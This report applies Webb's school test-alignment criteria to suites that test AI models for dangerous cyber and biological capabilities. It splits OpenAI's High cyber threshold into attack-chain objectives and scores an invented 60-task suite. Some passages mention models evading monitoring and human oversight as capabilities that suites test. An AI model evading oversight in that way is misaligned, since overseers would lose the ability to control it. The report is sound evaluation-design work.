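# Webb's alignment criteria applied to test suites for dangerous AI capabilities

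## What are Webb's criteria, and why apply them to tests of dangerous AI capabilities?

AI developers and government institutes test new AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. People then use the results to judge whether a system has reached the level at which it needs stronger safeguards. That judgment is sound only if the tests cover what is in the written description of the level. Otherwise, a system that has reached the level can fail because the tests leave out its strongest skill, or one that hasn't can pass because the questions are easy and cover only a small part of the subject.

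Schools have faced the same problem for longer. A US state sets standards for what its pupils should know, tests them, and infers from the scores how many of them know it. In the 1990s Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, developed criteria for checking whether such a test matches the standards. Four of them became the core of an approach that *Content Alignment in Standards-based Educational Assessment* (Reynolds and Moncaleano, 2021) calls one of the most popular. Little in the four criteria is specific to schools, since applying them requires a list of what a test should measure, the test itself, and some people who know the subject.

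### Thresholds, suites and their parts

A *threshold* is a written description of a capability level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. An invented example is "The system can break into a well-defended company network with little human help." A *suite* is the set of tasks that someone uses to judge whether a system has reached the threshold, and a *task* is each separately scored item, whatever its size. A suite for the invented threshold might have sixty tasks, some of them multiple-choice questions about network security and others simulated attacks on a practice network.

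Webb's method needs two more levels between the threshold and the task. A *category* is a broad capability within the threshold, such as finding weaknesses in a network. An *objective* is a specific sub-capability within a category, such as spotting a server that runs outdated software. When a rater judges that a task tests an objective, that counts as one *hit*. A single task can produce several hits. For example, a simulated attack in which the system must find an outdated server and then take control of it could give one hit on each of two objectives. Webb calls a category a "standard" and a task an "item." Other methods use different terms, and Martone and Sireci (2009) warn in *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction* that readers who miss the definitions will misread the results.

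"Alignment" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because in AI research it usually means giving AI systems the right goals. In this report it always means test alignment, the agreement between a test and the standards it should measure. Webb (1997), in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education*, defined it as "the degree to which expectations and assessments are in agreement" and work together to guide pupils towards what they should learn. The part about agreement applies unchanged to tests of dangerous capabilities, but the part about guiding learning does not, since nobody wants a test suite to guide an AI system towards those capabilities.

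Webb also distinguished alignment from validity, which concerns whether people draw appropriate inferences from a score. He considered alignment closest to content validity, or whether a test properly represents its subject. According to Martone and Sireci, older studies of content validity asked experts to sort test items into broad areas, whereas alignment studies usually match items to individual objectives. Both kinds of study check only part of what a sound conclusion needs. A suite could match its threshold perfectly and people could still draw the wrong conclusion from its results, for instance because the testers gave the system too little time.

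### From school reform to federal review

*Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems* (Forte, 2017) traces the idea that a state's tests should match its standards to a model of school reform that Smith and O'Day proposed in 1991. Its principle was coherence, meaning that one clear set of expectations should drive both the teaching and the tests. Congress wrote this principle into law in 1994 with the Improving America's Schools Act, which required states to adopt content standards and tests aligned with them.

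Webb found that most states had no formal and systematic procedure for checking whether their tests aligned with their standards. In a survey in the autumn of 1995, state testing directors said what alignment meant to them, and the most common answer was that they had designed the tests from the standards. In North Dakota, which used commercial tests, nearly everything on the tests measured something in the state's frameworks, but the tests left out 40% of the mathematics framework. A reviewer who checked only whether each item was relevant would have missed that gap.

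The Third International Mathematics and Science Study, which compared curricula and tests across some fifty countries, first asked national committees of experts for an overall rating of how well the two matched. When the same committee members repeated the ratings two years later, the results were unstable. The study's staff then switched to a finer method, in which trained committees divided textbooks, curriculum guides and tests into small blocks and coded each block on a common grid. Webb saw merit in the approaches then in use but thought they all lacked specific criteria for deciding when a match was good enough.

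His 1997 monograph supplied twelve, which a panel of testing experts, state specialists and researchers had helped to refine. They fall into five groups:

- content focus, with six criteria: categorical concurrence, depth of knowledge, range of knowledge, structure of knowledge, balance of representation, and the attitudes that pupils should form;
- progression across grades and ages, with two;
- equity and fairness, with one;
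- effects on teaching, with two;
- the fit of standards and tests with the wider school system, with one.

Each criterion had a verbal scale of "full", "acceptable" and "insufficient". On categorical concurrence, for example, a test was insufficient if it left out so much that pupils could do acceptably on it without understanding important topics. Webb offered the list tentatively and expected it to change, since nobody had yet tried it out.

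Webb's method changed considerably when he applied it to mathematics and science tests in four states in 1999. He used only four of the twelve criteria, all from the first group: categorical concurrence, depth of knowledge, range of knowledge and balance of representation. Martone and Sireci note that the others are harder to measure. Numerical cut-offs replaced the verbal scale, and two of the criteria also changed meaning. Depth of knowledge had compared the hardest thing the standards required on a topic with the hardest thing the test required, but now it measured the share of items that were hard enough. Balance of representation had compared each topic's weight on the test with its importance in the standards, and it became a measure of how evenly the items were spread.

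Most of the eight criteria that Webb set aside concern classrooms and have no obvious counterpart in AI testing. One exception is fairness, which requires that a test give every pupil a reasonable opportunity to show the full level of knowledge expected. An AI system may also lack that opportunity if its testers give it poor instructions, too few tools or too few attempts, and none of the four remaining criteria covers this problem.

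Federal oversight made alignment studies routine. The US Department of Education began peer reviews of state testing systems in 1999 and started a new round in 2005 under the No Child Left Behind Act. *Federal Review Puts State Tests Under Scrutiny* (Olson, 2005) reported that the reviews would reach 26 states by the end of November 2005. Teams of at least three experts read documents about the tests but did not examine the tests themselves. States had good reason to commission alignment studies, because the department's *Peer Reviewer Guidance* listed the results among the documents a state might submit, and federal Title I-A funds for disadvantaged pupils depend on meeting the requirements for standards and tests.

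The 2015 guidance called for evidence of alignment in content, range, balance and cognitive complexity, which are close to Webb's four criteria under other names. It did not require his method. Forte points out that a state could choose among several, and that a study by any of them supplies only a fraction of the evidence a state needs. Many chose Webb's. Bowzer and Dyke (2023) report that WestEd, a research organisation that has done such studies for more than 25 states and national bodies, has largely used his criteria. The federal reviews continue, although in July 2025 the Department encouraged states to seek waivers from requirements that include testing, according to All4Ed's *Assessing the Assessments* (2026).

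### How a Webb study runs

For example, *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments* (Webb, 2006) describes how eight raters spent three days in Madison comparing Wisconsin's reading tests for seven school grades with the state's reading standards. The raters were reading specialists and teachers who all had experience with earlier alignment studies. Each grade had a test of 59 to 63 items and four standards, which correspond to categories, with twelve objectives under them.

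The raters first trained on Webb's depth-of-knowledge (DOK) scale, which has four levels of cognitive demand: recall, skill or concept, strategic thinking, and extended thinking. Then, before anyone rated an item, they agreed as a group on a level for every objective. In each grade they put five objectives at level 1, one at level 2 and six at level 3.

Next, each rater went through the test alone, giving every item one depth level and matching it to the objective it fitted best, plus up to two others if it also tested them. If an item fitted a standard but none of its objectives, raters could match it to the standard as a whole. The Wisconsin raters never needed to do this, which Webb took as a sign that the state had written its objectives clearly.

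Raters could also flag a "source-of-challenge" problem, a flaw that makes a pupil who knows the material answer wrongly or lets one who doesn't answer correctly. In an AI suite, a simulated attack may likewise fail because the practice network has a fault, or a system may "solve" a task by coming across a file that contains the answer.

When no majority of raters had matched an item to the same objective, the group discussed it, but nobody had to change an answer. Webb then averaged the raters' figures for each standard and compared the averages with his cut-offs. If three raters find five, six and eight hits in a category, the mean is 6.3, so the category meets Webb's minimum of six even though one rater found too few. Webb regards such differences as legitimate and reports their size, while Martone and Sireci object that an average can hide serious disagreement about what an item measures.

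The output is a small table for each test that rates every standard "yes", "weak" or "no" on each criterion. The grade 3 table showed two faults. About 25 items matched the standard "analyze text", far more than the minimum, but most were at level 2 while all three of the standard's objectives were at level 3. The standard "evaluate and extend text" had only three items. Webb's remedy was to replace seven or eight of the 62 items. The grade 8 test met every criterion on every standard. A pupil's total score would not have shown this difference between the two tests.

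The cut-offs for these verdicts are listed below as Webb gives them in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, except that "task" and "category" replace his terms.

| Criterion | Question | Acceptable level | "Weakly met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Does each category have enough tasks? | At least 6 tasks per category | No such band |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | Are the tasks as demanding as the objectives they match? | At least 50% of the matched tasks at or above the level of their objective | 40% to 50% |
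| Range of knowledge | How many of a category's objectives does the suite test at all? | At least 50% of the objectives with one or more tasks | 40% to 50% |
| Balance of representation | Do the hits spread evenly over the objectives that have any? | Index of 0.7 or higher, where 1 is a perfectly even spread | 0.6 to 0.7 |

A test can meet some of the four criteria and fail others. Virginia's 1995 standards expected pupils to read bathymetric, geologic, topographic and weather maps. If map reading is a category and each type of map is an objective, a test with six items, all on weather maps, just meets categorical concurrence, which requires six items. It fails on range because it covers only one of the four objectives. Its balance is perfect because the index ignores objectives without items, and the only one left has all six. It would fail on depth too if the standards required pupils to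 interpret a weather map and the items only required them to name the symbols.

The cut-offs are conventions, and Webb allows stricter ones, for instance when a state wants its test to cover more than half of the objectives. He reports a near miss as "weakly met" because the shortfall may only reflect error in the ratings.

### Carrying the criteria over to AI suites

No published study appears to have scored a dangerous-capability suite by Webb's criteria, so applying them to such suites is this reference's own idea, and the resulting scores are its own too. The criteria are worth trying here because a state uses test scores to judge whether students meet written standards, much as a developer uses suite scores to judge whether a model reaches a written threshold. Both judgments can go wrong in the way North Dakota's tests did, when every task is relevant but a large part of the written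 standards or threshold goes untested.

In the main alternative to Webb's method, from the education organisation Achieve, experts discuss each item until they agree, and there are no fixed cut-offs. Forte quotes Achieve as saying that "There is no mathematical formula for matching a test to standards." That may well be right, and Achieve's method probably catches subtleties that Webb's averages miss. But explicit numbers have an advantage when a suite's makers have an interest in the verdict, because an outsider can repeat the count and say exactly where the results differ.

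Webb's acceptable levels may be far too lenient for tests of dangerous capabilities. He set each one by asking what would assure a state that a pupil *had* met the standards, whereas a developer often wants to show that a system has *not* reached a threshold.

Raters also can't start matching tasks to a threshold like the invented one above until someone has drawn up a list of categories and objectives for it, because the threshold is a single sentence that contains neither. Wisconsin gave its raters four standards and twelve objectives for each grade, worded clearly enough that the raters could place every item.

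## How is a capability threshold turned into a list that tasks can be matched to?

Most real thresholds are only a sentence or two long, nearly as short as the invented one. Their wording determines some of the choices in drawing up categories and objectives. The auditor makes the rest, and those choices can turn a pass into a fail without any change to the suite.

### The wording of four thresholds

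OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical level in each. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", meaning targets whose owners have made some effort to secure them, or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is therefore below the level only if it can do neither.

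There are also two ways to reach the Critical level. A model with tools reaches it if, with no human stepping in, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened against attack. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches the level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" against hardened targets when a human gives it only a general goal.

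This wording dates from April 2025 and still appears to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level, and it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI concluded two weeks later that Astra had reached the level, it still linked to the April 2025 framework, and November's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still has a section on evaluations for Critical cyber capabilities.

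*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement about Astra, also shows why an auditor should work from the framework itself. It summarises the Critical level as a model that finds unknown flaws and exploits them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That summary leaves out the words "critical systems" and "all severity levels", and it omits novel attack strategies as a route to that level. A suite of flaws in well-protected office software could match the summary quite well and still miss much of the official text.

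Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A system reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

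A system reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could use the model to do work, from design through to deployment, for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make several of these phrases more exact:

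- a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes;
- the specialists might number in the hundreds;
- "otherwise" refers to a world with no AI models better than those of 2023;
- the weapons could cause events at least comparable to COVID-19.

The table sorts the wording of all four thresholds by who acts, what they do, how much the AI system contributes, against what target, and on what scale.

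| Threshold | Actor | Task | Degree of help | Target | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber | None | Whole cyber operations, or finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Automation | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations; none for finding and exploiting | Enough to remove bottlenecks; no figure |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | None | Developing zero-day exploits, or devising and carrying out novel attacks | No human intervention, or only a general goal from a human | Hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | "Many" systems for zero-day exploits; none for novel attacks |
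| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Significant help | None | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a novel weapon | Replaces a world-leading specialist | None | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Both cyber levels describe the target and leave out the attacker, while both weapons levels do the reverse. Leaving out the attacker matters because the High level is about removing bottlenecks, and attackers have different ones. A lone criminal may be unable to write an exploit. A state intelligence agency probably has people who can, and may only lack the staff to attack a thousand networks at once. A suite for the criminal would test whether a model can supply the missing skill, and a suite for the agency would test whether it can repeat an attack across many networks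 with few staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, mentions both lower "barriers to entry for malicious actors" and attacks with greater impact, so it doesn't settle which attacker a suite should assume.

The scale of harm is easier to specify. OpenAI defines "severe harm", which all its levels are meant to prevent, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

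The degree of help has to be measured against a baseline, since "significant help" could mean an improvement on a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. CB-2 has a baseline in its footnote about 2023, and OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021. The text of CB-1 has none, so two auditors could reasonably choose different baselines and write different objectives.

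The High cyber level defines the degree of help as automation. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this level "pretty vague" and points out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. In that case, a suite that matched the text perfectly would miss the danger. Webb's criteria can't detect this kind of fault, because they measure only how well a test matches the standards.

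Some thresholds are not suited to being split into a list. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when its effect, measured against 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of the two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. A company could look for either result in its own output without giving a model any tasks, so there would be no test suite to audit.

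### Splitting one threshold

OpenAI's High cyber level is a useful example because part of its definition is fairly exact and part is very open-ended. The auditor starts by reading the definition phrase by phrase.

| Phrase in the High cyber level | Its place in the list | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling" | The purpose of the whole level, so no objective of its own | Whose bottlenecks |
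| "including by" | None, but it leaves room for other routes | Whether to add any |
| "automating" | A condition on every objective | How much human help is too much |
| "end-to-end cyber operations" | The categories | The stages of an operation |
| "reasonably hardened targets" | A condition on the objectives for whole operations | Which defences count |
| "discovery and exploitation" | Two objectives | Only a working definition of each |
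| "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | A condition on those two objectives | Relevance to which operations |

Only what a model does should become an objective. "Automating" and "reasonably hardened" are conditions under which it does those things. If the auditor made "works without human help" a separate objective, a single task could cover it while a human helped the model with all the others.

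The word "including" makes the two routes examples, so a model could in principle reach the High level in a third way, perhaps by running thousands of convincing scams at once. An auditor who splits only the two named routes gets a list that matches the examples but may not cover the whole level. I therefore expect a careful audit to state which routes its list covers.

The phrase "end-to-end" needs the most interpretation, because OpenAI doesn't list the stages it covers. An auditor can borrow the stages from one of the attack-chain models that security analysts use, which describe an intrusion as a series of steps from the first look at a target to the final damage. The split here has twelve objectives in three categories. The first category, getting in, covers reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery, exploitation and delivery. The second, staying and moving, covers lateral movement, privilege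 escalation, persistence, evasion, and command and control. The third, achieving the aim, covers locating data, exfiltration and disruption.

Only two of these twelve objectives, vulnerability discovery and exploitation, come from the text of the High level. Three more have some support elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI mentions new methods of command and control when it describes the risks of the Critical level. It lists getting past monitoring among the risks of the High level, which supports evasion, although that monitoring is OpenAI's own. It includes social engineering, or tricking people, in a separate capability called long-range autonomy, which partly supports delivery because attackers often get in through a deceptive email. The auditor supplies the other seven.

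CB-2 would need less of this because Anthropic's text already lists stages of the work (design of the agent, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination), which an auditor could use as starting categories. But the words "as relevant" come before the list, so someone still has to decide which stages matter for each weapon.

The auditor needs a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and why, to choose among the steps in an attack chain. A thief who wants a company's designs must locate the data and exfiltrate it, but has no use for disruption. A saboteur who wants to shut down a power grid needs disruption and may not need exfiltration. OpenAI's definition of severe harm seems to fit the saboteur better, because stealing from one company would rarely cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the list of twelve covers both aims.

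OpenAI maintains a threat model for each of its three areas, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves each one. The company's own auditors could take objectives directly from these documents. Outsiders have to reconstruct the threat models from what OpenAI publishes, such as the threat-modelling section of a system card, and may get them wrong.

The threat model should also define "reasonably hardened." One auditor might require up-to-date software and a firewall, and another might also require security staff who watch for alarms. The difference is large for some objectives, such as evasion, which takes no skill on a network that nobody is watching.

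The last step is to write each objective so that raters working separately will match the same tasks to it. "Understands lateral movement" is a poor objective because almost any question on the subject would fit. A better one is "Starting from one compromised computer on a defended company network, gain control of a second without human direction." Raters also need a rule for tasks that involve the right action under easier conditions, such as the same move on an undefended network. The rule closest to Webb's practice is to count these tasks as hits and record the difference in the depth rating.

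Anthropic gives a reason to be wary of fixed lists when it says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong overall argument, which leaves them free to change their methods as they learn more. A list can go out of date, and it can miss what nobody has thought of. Part of OpenAI's Critical level concerns such "novel strategies", which an auditor can't write down in advance. The best available objective may be a general one, such as "devise an attack that differs from all documented ones", which raters would find hard to apply.

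But Anthropic also concedes that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A written list at least makes the difference visible. If two auditors disagree about whether delivery belongs under the High level, they can argue about that item without rejecting each other's whole argument. The list can stay provisional as long as auditors record which version they used for each audit.

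The version of a threshold matters because thresholds change. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification and not a change of substance. The change is still substantial for an audit, because objectives for the old wording would centre on how much a team gains from the model, and objectives for the new one on whether the model can stand in for a specialist from start to finish. A suite that matched the old objectives might therefore match the new ones badly.

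### The grain-size problem

After choosing what belongs in the list, an auditor must still decide how finely to divide it into items, and the same test suite can score very differently depending on that decision.

Suppose a suite has 12 tasks. In four of them the model scans a network for open services, at depth-of-knowledge (DOK) level 2. In five it exploits a known flaw, and in three it raises its privileges on a computer, all at level 3. One auditor writes two broad objectives, "get into a defended network" and "take control of it", and places both at level 4 because each requires a long piece of connected work. The nine scanning and exploitation tasks match the first objective, and the three privilege tasks match the second. The suite passes on range of knowledge, at 100%, because both objectives have tasks, but fails on depth-of-knowledge consistency, at 0%, because no task reaches level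 4.

Another auditor divides each broad objective into five steps, which makes ten narrow objectives, each at level 2 or 3. The 12 tasks match only three of the ten: scanning, exploiting a known flaw and raising privileges. Range drops to 30%, below Webb's 50% minimum, but depth-of-knowledge consistency rises to 100% because each task is as demanding as the step it matches. The suite now fails on range and passes on depth, the reverse of its result under the first auditor's list, though the two auditors may agree completely about what the tasks contain.

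Categorical concurrence also depends on how the auditor divides the threshold into categories. If everything is in one category, that category has 12 tasks, twice Webb's minimum of six. If "getting in" and "taking control" are separate categories, the first has nine tasks and passes, but the second has only three and fails.

Narrower objectives don't always make depth easier to satisfy. They did in the example because the auditor cut a long piece of work into shorter steps. If the auditor had instead divided "get into a defended network" by type of target, such as company networks, hospitals and power stations, each objective would have stayed at level 4. The suite would then have done worse on range and no better on depth.

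This problem is milder in schools because a state writes its standards before anyone audits the test, and the auditor has to accept them. Nobody has written such standards for the High cyber level, so whoever decides how finely to divide the level into objectives may also want a particular result. A developer could write a few broad objectives to help its test suite meet Webb's range criterion, while a critic could write fifty to make the suite fail.

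Fixing the list before anyone looks at the suite would remove much of this freedom, especially if the people who write the list have no stake in the result. They also need a rule for when to stop splitting objectives. A reasonable one is to split an objective only if a system could plausibly do one part and not the other, and the difference would matter to the threshold. Finding a flaw and exploiting it would be separate objectives under this rule, since a model might be good at reading code and bad at building a working attack.

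Two sensible auditors could still apply the principle differently, so it would help to score the suite twice, once with the chosen list and once with a coarser or finer version. If a category fails on range both times, the suite probably has a real gap there. If it fails only with the finer list, the auditor should report, along with the verdict, how finely the list was divided.

### The example suite

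The table describes an invented suite of 60 tasks for the High cyber level, matched to the twelve objectives above. The last column shows how many tasks are at least as demanding as the objective they match.

| Category | Objective | What the system must do | Tasks | DOK level of objective | Tasks at or above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Reconnaissance | Learn which computers and services the target has | 4 | 2 | 4 |
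| Getting in | Vulnerability discovery | Find a flaw that could let an attacker in | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Getting in | Exploitation | Turn a flaw into working access | 24 | 3 | 15 |
| Getting in | Delivery | Get the attack to the target, for example by email | 0 | 3 | – |
| Staying and moving | Lateral movement | Go from one computer on the network to another | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Staying and moving | Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | 9 | 3 | 4 |
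| Staying and moving | Persistence | Keep access after a restart or a new password | 0 | 3 | – |
| Staying and moving | Evasion | Avoid detection by the target's defences | 0 | 3 | – |
| Staying and moving | Command and control | Send hidden instructions to compromised computers | 0 | 3 | – |
| Achieving the aim | Locating data | Find the files the attacker wants | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Achieving the aim | Exfiltration | Copy the files out of the network | 2 | 3 | 0 |
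| Achieving the aim | Disruption | Damage or shut down the target's systems | 0 | 3 | – |

In the row for vulnerability discovery, for example, the objective is at level 4 because finding an unknown flaw in a large program can take a long investigation in which each result shapes the next step. Only two of the suite's 14 tasks on this objective are that demanding. In the other twelve, the system might get a single page of code with one planted flaw.

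To keep the arithmetic simple, each task matches exactly one objective, so the number of hits equals the number of tasks. The raters also agree on every match and level, which real raters wouldn't.

Splitting the threshold into separate objectives creates a weakness, because OpenAI's text is about automating operations "end-to-end" and none of the twelve objectives is a whole operation. A model might manage every step separately and still lose track of its plan halfway through a real attack. An auditor of a real suite should probably add a thirteenth objective, at level 4, for carrying out an operation from reconnaissance to the final aim.

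## Does each capability have enough tasks?

The example suite has 42 hits in "getting in", 12 in "staying and moving", and 6 in "achieving the aim". All three categories pass on categorical concurrence, though the last has only the minimum of six hits.

This criterion is fairly easy to meet. According to Martone and Sireci, the mathematics tests in Webb's 1999 study of four states did best on it, although in every state at least a quarter of the standards had fewer than six items. The criterion also doesn't depend on which objectives the hits fall on, so the example suite passes even though five of its twelve objectives have no tasks.

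Another weakness is that raters count hits, and one task can produce up to three. Suppose a category has only two tasks, both long simulated attacks, and raters match each to three of the category's objectives. That makes six hits, so the category passes. Webb originally let the hits from one item fall under different standards. Martone and Sireci explain that he later dropped this because it could make a test seem to support more standards than it did. The change doesn't help here because each task's hits all fall in the same category. Suites with a few long tasks could easily pass this way, so an auditor should report the number of distinct tasks next to the number of hits.

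### Tasks that match no objective

A suite can also contain tasks unrelated to the threshold, and these don't lower its categorical concurrence. Forte describes a correction called *domain concurrence*, which her company, edCount, used in studies for Florida, Georgia, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. It is the share of a test's items that match at least one of the standards. If raters can match 67% of the items, the score is 0.67, and the goal is 1.

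The example suite scores 1 on domain concurrence because each of its 60 tasks matches an objective. If its developer adds 30 ready-made puzzles about breaking old ciphers, none of which matches an objective, domain concurrence falls to 60 out of 90, or 0.67, while categorical concurrence stays the same. The extra puzzles can also distort the overall score. A model that solves 15 of the original tasks and all 30 puzzles has an overall success rate of 50%, though it solved only 25% of the tasks that match an objective. If it solves the same 15 tasks but none of the puzzles, its overall rate is 17%, which makes it look weaker than it is.

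A suite built from existing benchmarks might well score low, because those benchmarks were written for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists cryptography among the skills they test, but it is not one of the twelve objectives. METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has a suite that also covers software engineering and machine learning, and most of those tasks would match nothing in the High cyber level. Neither organisation wrote its suite for OpenAI's threshold, so a low score would only be a reason not to use the suite to test for that threshold.

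For some capabilities, public benchmarks may have no tasks to borrow. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably it performs. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These percentages aren't domain concurrence scores, since they leave out questions that matched nothing. But they suggest that a suite built from public benchmarks for those three capabilities would have no hits, even if it had many questions.

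An unmatched task can also reveal an objective missing from the list. For example, a task about running thousands of scams at once would match none of the twelve objectives, though such scams are a possible third route to the High cyber level. An auditor should read the unmatched tasks before discarding them.

### Where the number six comes from

Webb chose six by estimating how many items it takes to sort students fairly consistently into those who have mastered a standard and those who haven't. He assumed that a single item has a reliability of 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of the variation in scores on it comes from real differences between students and the rest is noise. Some of the noise cancels out as a test gets longer.

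For the rest of the calculation he relied on a procedure that Subkoviak published in 1988. Webb doesn't show the steps, but two standard formulas reproduce his result. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one item, r, into the reliability of a test with n items:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For six items with a reliability of 0.1, R is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4. This is also the correlation to expect between the same students' scores on two equivalent tests. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is the mean, the share of students who get the same verdict from both tests is:

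A = 0.5 + arcsin(R) / π

With R at 0.4, A is 0.63, which is Webb's figure. This means about 63% of students would pass both tests or fail both. Two uncorrelated tests would agree on 50% of students, so six items raise agreement only 13 percentage points above chance.

Webb gives higher agreement for higher pass marks: 0.77 for a mark one standard deviation from the mean, and 0.88 for a mark 1.5 away. The arcsine formula used above only works for a pass mark at the mean, so these values are Webb's own. Most of this agreement would occur even if the tests measured nothing, because most students fail both tests when the pass mark is high. With normally distributed scores, two unrelated tests would agree on about 73% of students at the lower of these marks and 88% at the higher one, so six items do hardly any better than chance at the higher mark.

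He also had a practical reason for not going below six. If a test had fewer items and the average score was half marks, a pass mark one standard deviation above the average would let a student get only one item wrong, which he considered too strict for such a short test. But he never claimed that six was enough for important decisions about a student's mastery of one standard. He noted that states usually don't report results by standard, and that a state that did would want agreement above 0.63.

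Higher agreement takes many more items. For two tests to agree on 80% of students with the pass mark at the mean, each test's reliability, R, has to be about 0.81. That takes 39 items if each item has a reliability of 0.1, but only 10 if each has a reliability of 0.3. Even for schools, then, the right minimum number of items depends heavily on how reliable the items are and how many wrong verdicts the state can accept.

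### What the result shows about one model

The bigger problem for AI suites is that reliability is defined for a population of test-takers. An item has a reliability of 0.1 because students differ in what they know and their scores on the item slightly reflect those differences. An auditor with one model has no differences between test-takers to measure, so there is no value of r to put into the formula.

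If an auditor calculated reliability from the scores of fifty models, the result would depend on which models were included. Adding ten very weak old models would increase the real differences within the group and probably raise reliability, even with the same tasks. The pass mark is also a problem, because there is no reason for a capability threshold to be at the average of whichever models exist. Webb's agreement figure is a percentage of students, whereas a developer has to make a decision about a single model.

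A better question for an AI suite is what the results show about this model's success rate. Let p be the share of all tasks of a certain kind that the model would solve. If the suite contains n independent tasks drawn at random from that kind, the probability that the model fails them all is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

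If a model fails all six tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 39%, because a model that could solve almost two in five such tasks would still fail all six about one time in twenty. To bring the bound down to 5%, the model would have to fail 59 out of 59 tasks. Similarly, a perfect score of 6 out of 6 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%.

The table applies both kinds of reasoning to the example suite.

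| Category | Tasks | Categorical concurrence | Agreement between two tests, on Webb's assumptions | Highest success rate compatible with no task solved | Lowest success rate compatible with every task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 42 | Pass | 81% | 7% | 93% |
| Staying and moving | 12 | Pass | 69% | 22% | 78% |
| Achieving the aim | 6 | Pass | 63% | 39% | 61% |

Webb's rule gives the same result for all three categories, but failing every task in the first would be much stronger evidence than failing every task in the last. The upper bounds matter most when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because a single genuine success shows that the model can do at least that task.

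The bounds depend on the tasks being a random sample, but in practice people write or choose them. More than half of the tasks in "getting in" are about exploitation, so the bound of 7% holds for that mixture. It gives no information about "delivery", which has no tasks.

The choice of tasks can greatly affect the results. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting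 them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to eight AI safety test suites, most of which test whether a model gives harmful answers. They range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If it does so for one prompt in 1,000, a suite needs almost 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. At that rate, a popular suite of 520 prompts would show no harmful answers 59% of the time.

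Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, concedes that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. The conclusion that suites of this size can rule out common but not rare behaviour is still useful. A category with six or twelve tasks is far smaller than any of the eight suites, so it can rule out only very high success rates.

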